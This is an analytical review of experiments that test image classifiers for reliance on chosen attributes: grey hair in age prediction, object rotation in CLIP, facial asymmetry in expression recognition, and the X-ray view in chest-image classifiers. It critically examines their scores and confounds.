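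Penzel and Denzler suggest that the pre-trained networks are more accurate because they exploit such correlations better. The table is only weak evidence for this. When ResNet18 was trained from random weights instead, its accuracy fell by just one percentage point, while its average score fell by about 80%, meaning it responded far less to this person's hair.

Networks with higher scores also had more flips, with a correlation of about 0.92 across the sixteen networks in the table. This is reassuring, though the two measures should agree to some extent because they come from the same outputs. ConvMixer and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 are exceptions. The randomly initialised ConvMixer flipped more often than the pre-trained one despite its lower score, and the two vision transformers flipped about equally often although one scored twice as high as the other. The transformer result may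 be due to its accuracy of only 72.5% from a random start, since an uncertain network's outputs tend to lie closer to one half, where a small change is enough to flip the prediction.

The scores are higher than expected from outputs between 0 and 1. The text scales of the published example pictures fit steps of 0.15, which would give a series of 59 pictures. A single change from complete certainty of "young" to complete certainty of "old" would then score 1/58, or 0.017, and five of the eight pre-trained averages exceed this. Either the outputs rose and fell repeatedly, or Penzel and Denzler scored fewer than 59 pictures or used raw outputs, which have no upper limit. The hair scores can therefore be compared with each other, but not with the scores for fur colour.

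The randomly initialised Swin transformer (SwinT-S) never learned the task. Its accuracy was at chance level, its output hardly depended on the picture, and none of its predictions flipped, yet 19 of its 101 versions passed the permutation test. For the pre-trained MobileNetV3-L, predictions flipped 26 times and 78 results were significant. For the randomly initialised MobileNetV3-L, there was only one flip but 95 significant results, so counting significant results would have ranked these two networks in the wrong order.

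### Swings between epochs

The pre-trained DenseNet121's score rose and fell sharply between epochs, even late in training, although the network classified the unedited portrait correctly every time. Other architectures behaved similarly, but the averages hide these swings. Penzel and Denzler conclude that networks locally "forget" hair colour again instead of steadily learning to rely on it.

A small change in the network could also produce a large change in the score. The output for "young" often drops rapidly once the hair reaches a certain shade, and this threshold varies from epoch to epoch. If the drop came at a text scale of 9 after one epoch and at 11 after the next, the later version's curve would be nearly flat and its score close to zero, because the series ends at 9.75. Extending the series could show whether this happened, but the edits develop artefacts at higher scales.

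With either explanation, the result depends on when training stopped. Grey hair flipped the prediction of the pre-trained EfficientNet-B0 in 26 of its 101 versions, so a test of the last version alone could easily have found a flip or missed it. That doesn't matter to someone who wants to know about the version in use. But conclusions about an architecture or a training set should be based on tests of several versions, and preferably of several separately trained networks.

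### A second portrait

Penzel and Denzler repeated the study with another person labelled "young", using the same instruction and settings. This person has blond hair and visible make-up, and also differs from the first in hair length and perceived gender. This time the scores were very small. With rare exceptions, the networks predicted "young" throughout the edit and throughout training, and starting from ImageNet weights made little difference.

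Penzel and Denzler suspect that the make-up outweighed the hair, since make-up is strongly correlated with "young" in CelebA. They did not test this, which would require another edit to remove the make-up before the hair turns grey. If they are right, grey hair should then lower the output for "young".

Other explanations fit the result too. Blond hair is already light, so turning it grey-white changes the picture less than starting from black. The networks may also have been so certain about this person that their outputs had little room to move. With two classes, the output for "young" is

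$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}},$$

where $d$ is the raw output for "young" minus the raw output for "old". Suppose grey hair lowers $d$ by 3 in both portraits. If $d$ starts at 1, the output falls from 0.73 to 0.12 and the prediction flips. If $d$ starts at 8, the output falls from 0.9997 to 0.993, and the score is close to zero. Comparing the raw outputs would reveal whether the networks ignored the second person's hair or merely had stronger evidence for "young".

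We can conclude from two portraits that grey hair changes these networks' answers for some people and not for others, but not how often. We also can't tell whether pre-trained networks generally rely on grey hair more, because that difference almost disappeared in the second portrait. A random sample would let us estimate how often the answer changes. If the prediction flipped in 30 of 100 portraits, the true rate would probably lie between 22% and 40%. Editing 100 portraits in 59 steps each would take about seven and a half hours at the speeds measured for MGIE.

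### CLIP and the orientation of objects

The CLIP experiment used photographs, so it did not require an image editor. Penzel and Denzler placed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable in front of a neutral background and photographed each one through a full turn, which does not change the correct answer.

CLIP converts a picture and a piece of text into two lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$, and measures how well they match by their cosine similarity:

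$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

One classifies a picture by comparing it with a description of each class and picking the best match. Penzel and Denzler used ten descriptions per animal, such as "toy elephant" and "picture of an elephant", and averaged the similarities. The table gives the scores, which here measure the change in similarity per step.

| Toy in the picture | Descriptions of the same animal | Descriptions of the other two animals |
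|---|---|---|
| Stegosaurus | 0.00140 | 0.00142 (giraffe), 0.00157 (elephant) |
| Elephant | 0.00141 | 0.00141 (giraffe), 0.00178 (stegosaurus) |
| Giraffe | 0.00086 | 0.00096 (elephant), 0.00118 (stegosaurus) |

All nine responses were significant, but CLIP identified the correct animal at every angle. Rotation also tended to affect the match with the correct description least. In each row of the table, the correct animal has the lowest score or ties for it.

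The stegosaurus matched its descriptions best from the side and worst from the front or back. Its similarity to the other two animals peaked near the worst angles, so CLIP came closest to misclassifying it there. The poor match from the front is slightly surprising, because Penzel and Denzler expected most photographs of animals to show them facing the camera. The elephant and giraffe matched best shortly after a half-turn, when the giraffe's head was sideways to the camera. Penzel and Denzler believe the head is a crucial feature.

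A turntable can't turn an animal upside down, so the researchers also rotated a computer model of a frog around each of three axes, rendering one picture per degree. The similarity to the frog descriptions was lowest when the frog was upside down. The scores were 0.00161 and 0.00156 for the two rotations that tip the frog over, and 0.00095 for the one that resembles the turntable. The similarity fell less in one of the tipping rotations, possibly because the frog was seen from the front.

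The curves are more informative than the scores here. If the score is the change per degree, 0.00161 means a total change of about 0.58 over a full turn. But the average similarities in the published plot range only from roughly 0.24 to 0.32, and one smooth fall and recovery over that range would total 0.16. Most of the score would then come from small ups and downs between neighbouring angles, and we could learn little from it about upside-down views.

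Turning an object also changes which parts of it are visible. Most of the plates on a stegosaurus's back are hidden from the front, so a poor match may be due to the missing plates rather than the unfamiliar angle. For upside-down views, the two are easy to separate by rotating a photograph 180 degrees, which turns the animal over but keeps the same parts visible. If the similarity still drops, the orientation is responsible.

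Penzel and Denzler suggest using such curves to choose a good orientation for an input. Turning upside-down pictures the right way up takes almost no effort, so the evidence from one frog may be enough to justify it. The best sideways angle differed even among three toys, so a general rule would require many more objects.

### Facial symmetry and expression classifiers

Büchner and colleagues first asked 36 healthy people and 36 patients with facial palsy, which paralysed one side of the face, to imitate emotional expressions. Six classifiers trained on the FER2013 dataset recognised a happy expression in 97.4% of the pictures of healthy people but only 58.3% of the pictures of patients.

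Asymmetry is an obvious possible explanation for the gap, but the groups also differed in other ways. The researchers recorded the two groups with different cameras, and 28 of the patients were women, compared with 19 of the healthy participants. The gap also reversed for three classifiers trained on another dataset, RAF-DB, which averaged 56% on the patients and 44% on the healthy participants.

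Büchner and colleagues first ran independence tests on these pictures for 17 classifiers. They measured symmetry in two ways, by whether the person had palsy and by how similar the two halves of the face looked. The output for "happy" depended on symmetry in 33 of the 34 combinations of classifier and measure. These tests can't isolate the effect of symmetry because the cameras also differed, so the researchers then used rendered faces.

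#### How they graded symmetry

They used a three-dimensional face model, in which a face is a mesh of points and an expression moves these points. Leaving out head pose and lighting, the positions are

$$V(s, t) = V_0 + t\,(E_R + s\,E_L).$$

$V_0$ is the neutral face, and $E_R$ and $E_L$ are the movements that the full expression causes in the right and left halves. The number $t$ sets the expression's strength, and $s$ sets its symmetry. At $s = 1$ both halves move fully, and at $s = 0$ the left half stays neutral.

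Büchner and colleagues generated 200 faces. For each face, classifier and emotion, they searched for the expression that the classifier recognised most confidently. At each of the ten steps of symmetry, they also varied the expression's strength in 90 steps, like a three-second film of the expression appearing. With 17 classifiers and six emotions, this makes about 18 million combinations.

This gives much better control than a text instruction. Identity, lighting and camera angle stay exactly the same, and $s$ measures the property itself. The drawback is that the faces look rendered, while the classifiers had learned from photographs.

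#### How the classifiers responded

All 17 classifiers gave higher average outputs to more symmetrical faces, for all six emotions. The surprise output of one classifier, PosterV2, changed the most. It rose by an average of 0.0373 per step, or about 34 percentage points over the nine steps from a half-frozen face to a symmetrical one.

Fear generally had low scores, probably because the classifiers often failed to recognise it even on symmetrical faces. The classifier DDAMFN++ also had some of the lowest scores, but its two versions trained on the AffectNet dataset recognised happiness in only 0.35% of the pictures of healthy people. An output that is always low can't fall much, so these low scores are not evidence of robustness.

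Büchner and colleagues also compared four sizes of one architecture, EmoNeXt, and suggest that larger networks may absorb more of the bias in their training data. The pattern is not consistent, however. The largest version had the highest scores for four of the six emotions, but the second-smallest responded more strongly on average than the second-largest.

Part of the effect may come from the design. The search found the expression that maximised each classifier's output with both halves of the face moving fully, so almost any change to it lowers the output, whether or not the change makes the face lopsided. Freezing half of the face also removes half of the movement, and a weaker smile is harder to recognise even if it is symmetrical.

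One could check this with the existing pictures. A face with one half frozen ($s = 0$, $t = 1$) moves about as much in total as a symmetrical face at half strength ($s = 1$, $t = 0.5$). If the lopsided face gets a clearly lower output, asymmetry itself affects the output. If the two outputs are similar, the classifiers may just be responding to less movement.

#### What follows for patients

The six FER2013 classifiers recognised about 97% of the fully symmetrical rendered smiles and about 60% of those in which the left side moved half as far. These figures are close to the 97.4% for healthy people and 58.3% for patients. The match may be partly a coincidence, since patients differ in how severe their palsy is, but it suggests that reduced movement on one side is enough to cause errors of this size.

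The rendered faces also leave out part of the patients' condition. All 36 had synkinetic palsy, in which moving one part of the face triggers unwanted movements in another, such as an eye that closes during a smile. The face model can only reduce movement on one side, and Büchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could not simulate these unwanted movements. The classifiers may therefore respond more strongly or more weakly to these patients than the scores indicate.

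For a clinic, the fact that palsy can lower the output matters more than whether asymmetry or weak movement is the cause. A low output for "happy" is not good evidence that a patient is unhappy, and a rising output during treatment may reflect a recovering nerve rather than a better mood. Büchner and colleagues suggest using this link to grade the severity of palsy or to correct a classifier's output for patients.

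### Recent work on chest X-rays

Researchers in medical imaging have also begun to test whether classifiers rely on properties that the researchers choose in advance. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) tests for reliance on the view (the direction from which an X-ray was taken). The view can become a shortcut if, for example, staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed and everyone else standing up.

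The audit uses a generative model to change the view in every test picture and records how often the classifier's prediction changes at a threshold of 0.5. Each picture also has a control version with only ordinary image changes. As the researchers increased the bias in the training data, the change rate rose for the edited pictures and stayed flat for the controls. The controls lack the traces that a generative model leaves, but those traces would be present at every level of bias, so they can't easily explain the rise.

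This test used a planted bias, so it supports the approach but doesn't show anything about classifiers in use. It also compares each X-ray with one edited version instead of a graded series. That may be the right choice for a property like the view, which has no obvious halfway point.

The same paper reports that adding edited X-rays to the training data made classifiers less dependent on the view without making them worse at their task. For the final audit, the researchers used a different generative model from the one that had edited the training X-rays. Otherwise, a classifier might have seemed robust only because it had adapted to that model's images.

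*Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) proposes making such interventions a regular part of evaluating medical classifiers. Evaluators would change attributes that should not affect the diagnosis, such as a patient's demographics, and measure the stability of the predictions and the worst-case error.

Demographic edits need particularly careful checking. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) found that editing a medical finding in chest X-rays with ordinary guidance also shifted the apparent race and sex of the patient. If an edit to a patient's sex also added signs of disease, a classifier could correctly change its prediction because of those signs, and an auditor could mistake the change for bias.
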